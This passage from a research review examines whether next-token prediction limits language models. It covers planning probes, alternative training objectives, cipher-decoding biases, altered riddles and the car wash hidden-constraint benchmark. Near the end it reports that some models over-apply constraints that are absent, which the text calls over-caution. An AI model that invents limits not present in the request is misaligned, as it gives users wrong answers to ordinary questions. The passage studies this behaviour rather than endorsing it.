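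They found something similar in answers to questions. When they pushed a model towards an answer that starts with a consonant, it wrote "a" more often and "an" less often before it reached the noun.

These results count against the claim that next-token prediction cannot teach a model to look ahead. Maar and colleagues tested versions of the models from before and after instruction tuning and found planning in both, though it was stronger after tuning.

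There is good reason to expect next-token training to produce this kind of planning. A poet chooses the middle of a line to suit the rhyme, so a model that anticipates the rhyme will predict those middle words better and have a lower loss. Attention also lets later positions use what the network computed at earlier ones, so during training an error on a late token can change the earlier computations, even though the loss scores one token at a time.

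The planning is less elaborate than the "rabbit" example might suggest. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked for where models store the coming rhyme. In the largest models of three families, a simple classifier could identify the rhyme from the activations at the line break. This doesn't prove that the models use that information, so Ma and Rui replaced those activations with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this switched the rhyme up to 63 per cent of the time. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it had almost no effect, but replacing the activations at the last word of the first line worked well.

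Most models seem to keep attending to the word they have to rhyme with, without forming a separate plan at the line break. Whether this counts as planning depends partly on the definition. Maar and colleagues showed that it still affects the middle of the line, but it involves only one constraint and usually one short line.

Ma and Rui also used a classifier to try to predict upcoming tokens from the models' activations on ordinary text. The classifier did no better at eight tokens ahead than guessing from overall word frequencies. The models could still plan something less specific, such as the topic of the next sentence, but they don't appear to choose exact words that far ahead unless something like a rhyme requires it.

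### Predicting several tokens at once

Several groups have tried to encourage planning by changing the training objective. The simplest change is multi-token prediction, which has the model predict several upcoming tokens from each position, not just the next. On a path-star graph, a model at the start would have to predict the later points before seeing the first step, so it could no longer rely on looking up one connection at a time.

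Next-latent prediction changes the training signal differently. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) add a small network that predicts the model's internal state at the next token from its current state and that next token. For this to work, the model's current state has to contain whatever matters for later text. They prove that if a model fully achieves both this goal and next-token prediction, its states summarise everything in the preceding text that is relevant to what follows. Next-token training alone doesn't guarantee this, because a transformer can look back at earlier tokens when it needs them. The small network is discarded after training, so generating text takes no extra computation.

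Teoh and colleagues compared these objectives on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. To make 24 from 90, 8, 20 and 50, the player can multiply 90 by 8 to get 720, subtract 20 from 50 to get 30, and divide 720 by 30. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved when the added objective extended one or eight steps further ahead.

| Added objective | 1 step | 8 steps |
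|---|---|---|
| None (next token only) | 33.1 | 33.1 |
| Multi-token prediction | 39.2 | 57.3 |
| Next-latent prediction | 54.2 | 57.8 |

The models made most of their mistakes in the last equation. A model that started badly was left with numbers that couldn't produce the target, so it wrote a false equation to reach it. Next-latent prediction and multi-token prediction both helped, and with eight steps there was little difference between them. On path-star graphs, next-latent prediction did better, solving nearly all the puzzles in all three shapes tested, including one with seven arms. Multi-token prediction did not succeed on every shape.

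Multi-token prediction can also teach a model things that aren't true. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) show this in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, using a tiny model trained on two routes, one from A through C to E and the other from B through D to E. When they trained the model to predict only the next point, it learned only the connections in the data. When they also trained it to predict two points ahead, it strengthened a connection from A to D that never appeared in the data. The model had learned that E comes two steps after A, and because D leads to E, training favoured a jump from A to D. The researchers reduced such errors by also training each prediction to match the model's actual internal state at the later point.

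Most of these experiments are small. In Teoh and colleagues' experiment on simple children's stories, the models used 57 million parameters during generation. Multi-token prediction made these models worse at predicting the next token, while next-latent prediction did not. *LightMTP* (2026) also reports that training on several tokens can interfere with predicting the next one. Its method instead predicts a summary of the model's future internal states, and it matched ordinary training on general language benchmarks in models of up to 1.5 billion parameters.

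Shi, Pearce and colleagues (2026) made a more realistic comparison in *Hierarchical Latent Prediction for Language Models*. They trained models with one billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then tested them on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The model trained on next-token prediction solved 8.8 per cent of the problems on the first attempt, compared with 9.2 per cent for multi-token prediction and 10.6 per cent for next-latent prediction. Their own method, which also predicts a coarser summary several tokens ahead, reached 11.3 per cent. All three alternatives did better than next-token training, but the differences are far smaller than those on the puzzles designed to expose a failure to look ahead.

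### Filling in text in any order

Diffusion language models do not use a fixed left-to-right order. During training, the software hides a random share of the tokens, from almost none to all of them, and the model learns to fill them in from the visible ones. To generate text, the model can start with a fully hidden passage and fill in the tokens in any order.

*The Factorization Curse* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) tested this kind of training on a star graph with two arms. The model trained this way solved every puzzle, while the one trained on ordinary next-token prediction solved 50 per cent, the same as guessing. Random hiding may help for the same reason as Saparov and colleagues' mixture of easy and hard problems, which is that the model can build up the full strategy gradually. Sometimes the first step is hidden but the second is visible, so the model needs only one backward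 lookup. At other times it needs two or three.

Diffusion-style training also helps a model recall facts in a different order from the one it read them in. A model that has learned "Paris is the capital of France" from left to right may be unable to name the capital of France, because it never had to predict "Paris" from "France". Kitouni and colleagues trained models with 100 million parameters on Wikipedia passages and questions. On questions that reversed the order of the text, the model with diffusion-style training answered 7.9 per cent correctly and the next-token model 4.3 per cent. On questions in the original order, the next-token model did better, with 14 per cent correct against 11 per cent.

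Kitouni and colleagues think the main drawback is that learning to predict any part of a text from any other part is much harder than learning to predict the next word. Their models often needed long training before they improved on the reversed questions. The experiments were small, so they don't show whether the advantages would hold in a large model.

### LeCun's case for abstract prediction

Yann LeCun, a prominent deep learning researcher, has a more fundamental objection, which is that models should not predict raw data at all. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by a team at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, summarises his argument, which is mainly about images and video. He argues that a model that has to predict every pixel of a street scene will use much of its capacity on shadows and textures. A better model would turn the scene into an abstract representation and predict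 only how that representation changes.

The argument partly applies to language. Suppose a model gives "sofa" and "couch" even odds as the next word in one sentence, and "walk" and "drive" even odds in another. The next-token loss is one bit in both cases, though the second choice matters much more. A model that predicted meanings could ignore the choice between synonyms and concentrate on whether to walk or drive. But words are already far more abstract than pixels, so there is less irrelevant detail to remove.

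Abstract prediction has its own problems. A model that predicts its own representations can achieve a perfect score by making them all identical. Teoh and colleagues guard against this by preventing training from adjusting the target representation. The Shanghai team worries that an abstract representation may drop something important without anyone noticing. They accept that exact reconstruction shouldn't be a model's final goal, but think that attempting it is a good way to find out what the representation has lost.

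The largest trial with text comes from another team in Shanghai, the Intern-NCP Team, whose *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes its method as an extension of LeCun's principle to language. The model combines the internal states of neighbouring tokens into a single "concept", learns to predict the next concept from the previous ones, and uses that prediction to help choose the next tokens. It still trains on the next-token loss, so concept prediction supplements next-token prediction.

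The model has 8.9 billion parameters and was trained on 5.73 trillion tokens. It beat OLMo-3-7B, an open model trained on the same data, by an average of 2.45 points across a range of benchmarks and by 5.99 points on school mathematics problems. OLMo-3-7B is smaller, so some of the difference may come from size. The new design nearly matched the training loss of a standard model of the same size using 85 per cent as much computation. That is a useful saving, but it isn't evidence of a new ability. *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (2026), an earlier test of the same idea, added concept prediction to an existing Llama model with 8 billion parameters, which raised its average score on four benchmarks by only 0.4 points.

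The gains from these objectives are in graph puzzles, arithmetic, programming, recall and general benchmark averages, not in contextual judgement. A direct test would be to train two models of the same size on the same text with different objectives, then ask both questions like the one about the car wash, including versions where walking is the right answer. Even if one model did clearly better, Corielli's sufficiency gap would remain, because no training objective can give a model information about circumstances that its input doesn't reveal.

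## Do likely words pull a model away from the right answer?

A language model can fail at a task that requires no planning and states every fact it needs. One example is decoding a cipher in which the sender has moved each letter 13 places along the alphabet. The reader moves each letter back, and the procedure is the same whether the message is sensible or absurd. In *Embers of Autoregression*, Thomas McCoy and colleagues predicted that the content of the message would still affect how well a language model decodes it, because pretraining rewards the model for predicting probable text.

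The researchers compare the problem to back pain. The human spine evolved from that of animals that walked on four legs, and it causes trouble now that people walk on two. Similarly, a model trained to predict internet text may keep tendencies from that training when it does other tasks. The researchers expected models to do better when a task is common in the training text and when the correct answer is a likely string of words, and they expected the probability of the input to matter less.

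### Own or owl?

The correct decoding of one coded message was "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", but GPT-4 decoded the last word as "own". The cipher turns "owl" into "bjy" and "own" into "bja", so the coded words differ by only one letter.

Bayes' rule shows how a model could make this mistake. Suppose that after "a bridge of their", the prior odds of "own" over "owl" are 1,000 to 1 (the numbers here are invented). A perfect decoder would ignore these odds when it read "bjy", since "bjy" can't stand for "own". But if the model has learned the cipher imperfectly, the coded letters might favour the right word by only 50 to 1. If the coded word is "bja", the letters and the prior both favour "own", and the combined odds on it are 50,000 to 1. If the coded word is "bjy", the letters favour "owl" by 50 to 1, but the prior favours "own" by 1,000 to 1, so "own" wins by 20 to 1.

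| How strongly the letters favour the right word | Probability given to "own" when it is right | Probability given to "owl" when it is right |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to 1 | over 99.9% | 5% |
| 1,000 to 1 | over 99.9% | 50% |
| 10,000 to 1 | over 99.9% | 91% |
| With certainty | 100% | 100% |

In each row, the model reads the letters equally well in both cases. The researchers claim only that a system trained to predict text should tend to behave as if it carried out this calculation, not that models actually do so.

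This problem differs from Corielli's coin, where even an ideal predictor would be overconfident because the input lacked the fact that determined the answer. With the cipher, the input determines the answer and the uncertainty comes from the model, so a model that learned the cipher better would stop making the mistake.

### The original experiments

In 2023 the researchers tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, asking for the answer without a chain of thought. For tasks that used whole sentences, they took 100 sentences from a news site, replaced some words with unlikely ones of the same length, then shuffled the words to make a third, even less likely set. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" and then "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" For acronyms, they compared common words with rare ones. The table gives GPT-4's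 accuracy in per cent for the most and least likely answers.

| Task | Likely answer | Unlikely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift of 13 letters | 51 | 13 |
| Put a reversed list of words back in order | 97 | 53 |
| Translate from Pig Latin | 83 | 28 |
| Form an acronym from first letters | 76 | 67 |

GPT-3.5 showed the same pattern. When GPT-4 could hardly decode a cipher, it produced familiar text instead, as the Bayesian account predicts. Given one message shifted by ten letters, it answered with the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech.

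The researchers then compared common tasks with rarer ones that needed much the same steps. These are again GPT-4's scores:

| Common task | Accuracy | Rarer task | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift of 3 letters | 76 | Decode a shift of 2 letters | 2 |
| Join the first letters of words | 76 | Join the second letters | 3 |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 | 33 | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0 |
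| Sort words alphabetically | 80 | Sort words in reverse | 32 |
| Write in Pig Latin | 39 | Write in a made-up variant | 13 |

GPT-4 scored at least 50 per cent on ciphers that shift letters by one, three or 13 places, and below 3 per cent on all other shifts. A shift of two is no harder than a shift of three, but people who explain ciphers often use three because Julius Caesar did. A shift of 13 is common because online forums use it to hide spoilers. GPT-4 also applied the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit (multiply by 9/5 and add 32) more accurately when the question mentioned temperature.

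Two checks support the explanation. GPT-4 sorted numbers about equally well in ascending and descending order, which are both common tasks, scoring 82 and 80 per cent. Both models could also spell more than 99 per cent of a sample of 1,000 single-token words, so reading tokens instead of letters probably doesn't make ciphers an unfair test.

### What changed with reasoning models

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, gave some of the same tasks to o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. Its accuracy on shift ciphers was much higher than GPT-4's but still ranged from 47 per cent for the least likely answers to 92 per cent for the most likely. The model also tended to use more tokens in its hidden chain of thought when the answer was unlikely, on all four tasks where they varied the answer's probability.

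With o1, the disadvantage on rare tasks mostly disappeared. It scored 100 per cent on first-letter acronyms and 99.9 per cent on the rarer second-letter ones. Scores that high could hide a remaining difference, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting the list alphabetically than in reverse. It decoded ciphers with shifts of 12 and 13 about equally well when the message was a likely sentence, but did better with 13 when the message was unlikely. Even where accuracy was equal, o1 used far more thinking tokens on the rare versions of the cipher and acronym tasks.

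A chain of thought lets a model convert a message one letter at a time, which strengthens the evidence from the letters. In a small example from *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), GPT-4o, an older model without reasoning training, correctly decoded a message when it wrote out the letter substitutions, but got the reverse task wrong when it answered directly. Writing out the steps doesn't remove the bias altogether, because the steps are also generated text. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a model may also be more likely to generate reasoning that leads to more plausible answers.

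No one seems to have published a direct repeat of these experiments on models from 2025 or 2026, so the size of the effect in current models is unknown. Indirect evidence suggests that an unusual task is no longer a serious obstacle in itself. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) reports tests from October 2026 in which Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol almost always solved hard Snowflake puzzles, an obscure variant of sudoku, but did much worse on a collection of very hard ordinary sudokus. The two sets weren't matched for difficulty, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of rarity, but difficulty clearly mattered more here.

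### Familiar puzzles with the trick removed

Altered puzzles test a similar idea in ordinary language. A well-known riddle asks how a cowboy can ride into town on Friday, stay three days and ride out on Friday. The answer is that his horse is called Friday. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed the second "Friday" to "Monday", so that counting the days gives the answer. They made 30 pairs of original and altered riddles and gave them to nine models, with extended reasoning switched off, and to 100 people, who each answered six questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

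| Who answered | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50.5 | 80.5 |
| Average of nine models | 84.9 | 50.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7 | 34.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 43.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 86.0 |

In about 91 per cent of their errors on altered riddles, the models answered as if there were a trick when there wasn't. This can be reasonable, since a person who asks "How is that possible?" about something unremarkable might well be hinting at a trick, though most of the human participants gave the plain answer.

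The researchers also gave each model the first 40 per cent of each original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The more closely a model could recite a riddle, the better it did on the original and the worse on the altered version, which links the errors to memorised training text. But a model can memorise riddles and still solve altered versions of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each recited 43 per cent of the riddles almost perfectly, yet Gemini answered most of the altered ones correctly. Next-token pretraining alone can't explain the difference between the two models, since both went through it.

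Reasoning models also struggled with altered logic puzzles. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) took 25 classic puzzles that leading models solved almost perfectly and wrote 149 variations on them. OpenAI's o3 solved 60 per cent of the variations and Gemini 2.5 Pro 58 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before answering. o3 solved 48 variations that GPT-4o missed, and missed only three that GPT-4o solved. The gain may not come from reasoning alone, because o3 and GPT-4o differ in other ways.

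Some of these variations are also so strange that the scores are hard to interpret. In one, a dog crosses a river in heavy rain on a hot day without using the bridge or getting its fur wet. A multiple-choice version asks which is more likely, that the river is frozen or that the dog is bald.

What-if questions ask a model to set aside the real world for much longer. *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) introduced WhatIfBench, a set of 220 questions such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. A language model graded the answers for causal reasoning and for how well they met criteria specific to each question. GPT-5.5 scored highest of the six models, with 64.6 out of 100. Among its answers that scored below 60, 14.5 per cent drifted from the premise, compared with 30 to 39 per cent for the other models. For every model, gaps in the chain of cause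 and effect were more common than drift. The paper reports no matching set of questions about real events, so the scores don't show how much of the difficulty came from the unlikely premises.

### Prediction, practice or something else?

Any learner tends to be worse at what it has practised less, so GPT-4's failure with a shift of two could come from how rare that shift is in the training text, whatever the training objective. The effect of likely answers is stronger evidence of a bias from next-token prediction, because the cipher stays the same and only the message changes. Practice could still play a part, because, as *Embers of Autoregression* points out, a model has probably seen the coded form of "time" more often than that of "emit".

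Errors like "own" for "owl" are harder to explain by lack of practice alone, because the model replaces the correct word with a more likely one. The researchers tested this with sentences where they had replaced one word with a similar but implausible one. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the plausible word more often than the correct, implausible one. This fits the prediction account well, but it isn't specific to predicting the *next* token. A model trained to fill in hidden words would also learn that "own" is far more likely than "owl" in that sentence.

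Architecture seems to make little difference to how models learn these patterns. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) compares transformers with two other designs, Mamba and RWKV. In all three, word frequency, the probability of short word sequences and similarity of meaning explained much of the models' behaviour during training. The paper suggests that the prediction task may be the main cause of this behaviour. However, all the models were trained on next-token prediction, so the comparison can't show what a different objective would do.

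Architecture also causes some failures that look similar. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro to copy strings of two symbols. All three made many mistakes and did worse when the string repeated itself more exactly. A preference for probable text doesn't easily explain this, since a repeating pattern is easy to predict. Wen and colleagues think models find their place in a string by matching nearby text, which fails when many places look alike. They changed small transformers to represent each position as a row and column in a grid. After training on short strings, these models could perfectly copy strings hundreds of times longer.

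Some unusual tasks are also harder in themselves. *TempoBench* (Holzer, Fishell and colleagues, 2025) gave models the complete rules of simple machines. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, scored 96 per cent at tracing what a machine would do but 32 per cent at identifying which inputs were necessary for a result. For example, if a software change needs both passing tests and a reviewer's approval, and the reviewer has refused, the change stays on hold whether or not the tests pass. Models often listed the tests as a cause anyway. Finding the necessary inputs takes more work because the model has to check what would have happened if the inputs had been different. But lack of practice matters too, since fine-tuning much smaller models on such problems greatly narrowed the gap. Fine-tuning still trained them to predict tokens, so that objective didn't prevent them from learning the skill.

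Probability affects people too. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) reviews studies showing that a word's predictability helps explain how long people take to read it. People also sometimes interpret an unlikely sentence as a more likely one. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy and his colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which participants who read "The mother gave the candle the daughter" often took it to mean that the daughter received the candle. They expected people to be better than models at ignoring probability when decoding a cipher, but they didn't test this.

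### When the likely answer is the better guess

A bias towards likely words helps when the input is unreliable. Suppose people mean "own" 1,000 times as often as "owl" in a certain phrase, but mistype it as "owl" once every 500 times. For every million people who mean "own", 2,000 will type "owl" by mistake, and another 1,000 will type it because they mean it. A reader who always takes "owl" to mean "own" will be right two times out of three. The same bias helps a model understand misspelled questions and poor transcripts.

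The pull toward likely words does harm when an unusual detail is correct and important, such as an odd surname in a contract or a changed number in a familiar problem. In the typing example, if people made the mistake only once in 10,000 times, there would be 100 typos for every 1,000 times someone meant "owl", and correcting the word would usually be wrong. Good judgement therefore depends on knowing how reliable the input is, as well as what people usually write.

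The same trade-off may apply to practical questions and to medicine. *BrainBench* (2026) attributes many errors on practical questions to models giving answers that would be right in most similar-sounding situations. In medicine, the familiar diagnosis is usually but not always correct.

A model could limit the harm by checking its work more carefully when a case is unusual, but it would first have to identify the case as difficult. In 2023, McCoy and his colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate the difficulty of 15 questions it had answered incorrectly, on a scale from one to ten, and it rated all of them a one.

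## Do models notice the unstated fact that decides a practical question?

In February 2026, a Mastodon user asked four chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash their car. All four recommended walking, and the question went viral. For a short trip, "walk" is usually both the right advice and the most likely answer, but in this case the user had to drive because the car needed to be at the car wash.

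Felix Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* (2026), tried it on many more systems. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. On a single try, 42 chose "walk" and only 11 chose "drive". Wunderlich then asked each model ten more times:

| Correct answers out of ten | Number of models |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5 |
| 7 or 8 | 3 |
| 1 to 6 | 12 |
| 0 | 33 |

The five consistently correct models were Claude Opus 4.6, Grok-4 and three versions of Gemini. Some correct answers came from bad reasoning. Perplexity's Sonar first chose "drive" because walking burns calories, and producing food to replace them causes pollution. In the ten later runs, it made the same argument but chose "walk" every time.

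The survey company Rapidata put the same question and options to 10,000 people, and 71.5 per cent chose "drive". Seven of the 53 models did better. Some people may have answered carelessly, but random answers alone would explain the result only if 57 per cent of people had chosen without reading the question. More likely, the short distance misled some of them, as it did the models, or they understood the question differently.

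The models that chose "walk" mostly wrote about saving fuel or avoiding the trouble of parking. A few mentioned the deciding fact but still recommended walking. In the raw answers published by Opper, the company that ran the test, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote that the owner would "need to drive it there anyway for the actual washing", but recommended walking "for the initial trip to assess or pay".

### The frame problem

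In 1969, the AI researchers John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described an older form of this difficulty, which they called the frame problem. They wanted programs to reason about actions using formal logic. Suppose a program has a rule that walking to a place puts a person there. The rule doesn't cover what stays the same, so the program can't prove that the person's car is still in the driveway. Someone has to add a rule for each fact that each action leaves unchanged. With 20 actions and 100 facts, that means up to 2,000 rules, most of them too obvious for anyone to mention.

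People now often use the term more broadly, for the problem of working out which unstated facts matter without checking all of them. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, calls the car wash question a clean modern example.

A language model doesn't need anyone to write the 2,000 rules, because it can learn from text that parked cars stay where they are. Jo's experiments suggest that Claude Sonnet 4.5 does learn this. Whenever the model failed to recommend driving, Jo asked how the car would get washed if its owner walked, and the model corrected itself in 55 of 58 cases. This suggests that the model had failed to recognise that the car's location was relevant. The follow-up question was a strong hint, though, so the result doesn't show that the model could have found its mistake on its own.

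### How distance competes with the constraint

*The Model Says Walk* includes the most detailed study of the car wash question. Yubo Li and colleagues measured how much more probable "walk" was than "drive" when seven open models answered without first writing any reasoning. They varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, then did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is close.

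Each model's preference for walking to the car wash faded as the distance grew, much as it did for the coffee shop, with a correlation between the two curves of 0.80 to 0.97. A model that applied the hidden constraint properly would prefer driving to the car wash at every distance. The need to bring the car lowered the whole curve by a roughly constant amount, but in six of the seven models this was not enough to make "drive" the preferred answer at 100 metres.

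The scores below are natural logarithms of the odds, so a positive score means that the model prefers "walk".

| Model | Coffee shop at 10 m | Car wash at 10 m | First prefers driving to coffee shop | First prefers driving to car wash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | 10 km | 1 km |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | Never | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

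For Qwen3-32B at 10 metres, the odds in favour of walking were about 4,400 to 1 for the coffee shop and 130 to 1 for the car wash. The constraint cut the odds by a factor of about 33, but they started too high for that to change the answer. Prior odds also outweigh the evidence in the "own" and "owl" example.

GPT-OSS-120B was the only one of the seven models to get the original question right. The constraint shifted its answers by 2.5 on average, only slightly more than the 2.0 for GPT-OSS-20B. GPT-OSS-120B succeeded mainly because its preference for walking was weak to begin with. The constraint shifted Qwen3-4B the most, by 10.1 on average, but it also had by far the strongest preference for walking and got the question wrong.

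These scores are only a crude guide to what a model would recommend after thinking. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, still scored walking higher when the coffee shop was 100 kilometres away. The scores also describe how the answer depends on the question, not what happens inside the network. An earlier version of the paper reported that the distance had 8.7 to 38 times as much influence as the goal of washing the car. In the revised version, the ratio ranges from 0.5 to 38, depending on the model and on how the researchers reworded each part, so they treat it only as a rough ranking.

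One would expect these results if the models had learned from text to associate short distances with walking. But a model trained on the same text with a different objective could learn the same association, and Li and colleagues didn't test one.

### Which constraints are hardest?

To see whether the problem extends beyond car washes, Li and colleagues wrote a test of 500 prompts and gave it to 14 models, asking each question ten times. The 142 core prompts are everyday questions, each with one of five kinds of hidden constraint. The rest are variations on these and ordinary questions for comparison. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers to the core questions.

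| Kind of constraint | Example | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | The car has to be at the car wash | 61.5 |
| Procedure | The shop has already closed | 81.7 |
| Scope | A petrol station won't repair a tyre | 83.9 |
| Capability | One person can't carry a sofa home on foot | 91.0 |
| Validity | A car with a flat tyre isn't fit to drive | 93.3 |

On average, models were much worse at noticing that an object had to be present than at noticing the other constraints. Scores on the presence questions varied widely, with Gemini 3.1 Pro answering 91 per cent correctly and Llama 4 Scout 29 per cent.

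Accuracy also depended on the wording. Nineteen of the scenarios had three versions, with a strong, medium or weak cue towards the wrong answer. In the car wash scenario, the car wash was 50 metres from the front door, ten minutes away on foot or two miles away, respectively. Accuracy across the 19 scenarios was 70 per cent with the strong cue, 76 per cent with the medium one and 84 per cent with the weak one.

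The test also included versions where the constraint no longer applied, so the tempting answer was right. One replaced washing the car with collecting a gift card from the car wash. Models did worse on these versions overall, which suggested that some were giving the answer the constraint required even when it didn't apply. But the rewritten questions differed from the originals in many other ways. For example, the gift card was for a friend's birthday, while the original question mentioned a road trip. Li and colleagues therefore built a smaller test with pairs of questions that were much more alike.

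### Paired questions and selectivity

The new test has 100 scenarios, each with two versions. A small edit removes the constraint and reverses the right answer, while the options stay the same and the length changes by at most two words. In an invented example, the choice is whether to walk or drive across the street, and the edit changes the purpose from "vacuum my car" to "insure my car". Only vacuuming requires the car to be there. Li and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least four out of five human raters chose the intended answer to each version.

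Accuracy on questions with a hidden constraint can't distinguish a model that notices the constraint from one that always answers as if there were one. For example, a model that always answers "drive" would be right whenever it was asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash. Selectivity corrects for this by taking how often a model gives the constrained answer when the constraint applies and subtracting how often it gives that answer when the constraint is absent.

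Claude Opus 4.6 gave the constrained answer every time the constraint applied and 18 per cent of the time when it didn't. Its selectivity is the difference between these two rates, 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82. A perfect model would score 1, and a model that always or never gave the constrained answer would score 0.

| Who answered | Constrained answer when it applies | Constrained answer when it doesn't | Selectivity |
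|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Human raters | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest accuracy of the ten models on questions where the constraint applied, but only the fourth-highest selectivity. GPT-5.4 was more accurate than Qwen3-32B on those questions but less selective. (The selectivity scores use unrounded rates.)

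The human figure is optimistic because the same raters' answers determined which scenarios stayed in the test. Li and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least 80 per cent of raters gave the constrained answer when it was right and at most 20 per cent gave it when it was wrong. This guaranteed a human selectivity of at least 0.60, however the raters did on the discarded scenarios, but set no minimum for the models. DeepSeek V4 Pro's narrow lead over the raters shows that a language model can do very well on these questions, but the comparison can't show how the other models would rank against people whose answers hadn't been used to select the scenarios.

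Presence was again the hardest kind of constraint. When a question needed a constrained answer, the ten models gave one on average 73 per cent of the time for presence and at least 92 per cent of the time for every other kind. GPT-5.4 accounted for all the other constraints but only 47 per cent of those involving presence. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted to a car, the models answered "drive" only 46 per cent of the time on average.

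Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got every presence question right. Both were also pretrained on next-token prediction, so that objective doesn't make the failure inevitable. However, the test had only 16 presence scenarios, and both models sometimes applied constraints that weren't there.

Automatic grading can lower a model's score on scenarios without the constraint, just as the model's own over-caution can. Li and colleagues gave a grading model a description of each scenario's constraint, even when it was grading answers to the version without that constraint. The grader then marked 95 of 96 correct answers to those versions as wrong. Without the description, it made no such mistakes.

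### Can a better prompt fix it?

Jo tested whether instructions could help Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the car wash question. Some versions of the prompt used STAR, a technique for answering job interview questions in four steps: situation, task, action and result. Others described the user, including that she was at home with her car parked in the driveway. Jo ran each version 20 times.

| Instructions | Chose "drive" |
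|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Act as an expert adviser | 0% |
| Adviser, with facts about the user and car | 30% |
| Adviser, with STAR | 85% |
| Adviser, with STAR and the facts | 95% |

Making the model state the task before answering helped much more than telling it where the car was. With STAR alone, the stated task was about getting the car to the car wash in all 17 correct answers, and about getting the person there in the three wrong ones. STAR gave the model no new information, but writing down the right task made "drive" a more likely continuation.

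A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), tested the same short STAR prompt on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, which answered correctly 100 times out of 100. Jo then gave the model the instructions from a real interview-coaching app, which were more than 60 lines long and included the same STAR steps. Accuracy fell to 0 per cent with one user profile and 30 per cent with another.

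Jo thinks the model failed because it answered before reasoning, which the app's instruction to "lead with specifics" encouraged. In a separate trial with the app, the model wrote "Short answer: Walk", worked through the four steps, noted that the car had to be there, and ended by recommending driving. Bachmann and Nagarajan's graph puzzles similarly became easy when the model could write the simple steps before the hard decision.

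This suggests that writing one token after another is part of the cause, since a model can't go back and change its opening word. But the long prompt also limited the length of answers and asked the model to play a job candidate, and Jo didn't test the effect of changing the order alone. Jo also didn't run Sonnet 4.6 without instructions, so it isn't clear how much of the perfect score was due to STAR.

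Walking was never the right answer in Jo's experiments, so they couldn't show whether STAR made the model identify the constraint or just output "drive" more often. Li and colleagues were able to distinguish the two with their paired questions. They tested three prompt additions on four models, asking each model to think step by step, list the conditions the goal requires, or break the goal into steps and resources. Only one of the 12 combinations produced a statistically reliable gain in selectivity, a small increase of 0.04 for DeepSeek R1 when asked to break down the goal.

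Listing the conditions made GPT-5.4 give the constrained answer more often when that answer was wrong, but hardly more often when it was right. All the constraints that GPT-5.4 had missed involved presence, so the prompt barely helped with questions like the one about the car wash.

A fourth prompt asked models to imagine that the most obvious resource or place in the question was unavailable. DeepSeek R1's selectivity fell from 0.84 to 0.53 because the model began treating nonexistent constraints as real.

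Overall results had looked better on the 500-prompt test, where listing the conditions raised the share of questions that Llama 4 Scout answered correctly all ten times from 51 to 58 per cent. That improvement came entirely from questions without a hidden constraint. On questions with one, the share fell from 67 to 57 per cent. GPT-5.4 improved on both kinds, but results on the closer pairs didn't confirm this improvement. Li and colleagues tried only one wording of each prompt, so a different wording might work better. They also didn't vary how much computation the models used for reasoning.

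### Salience bias

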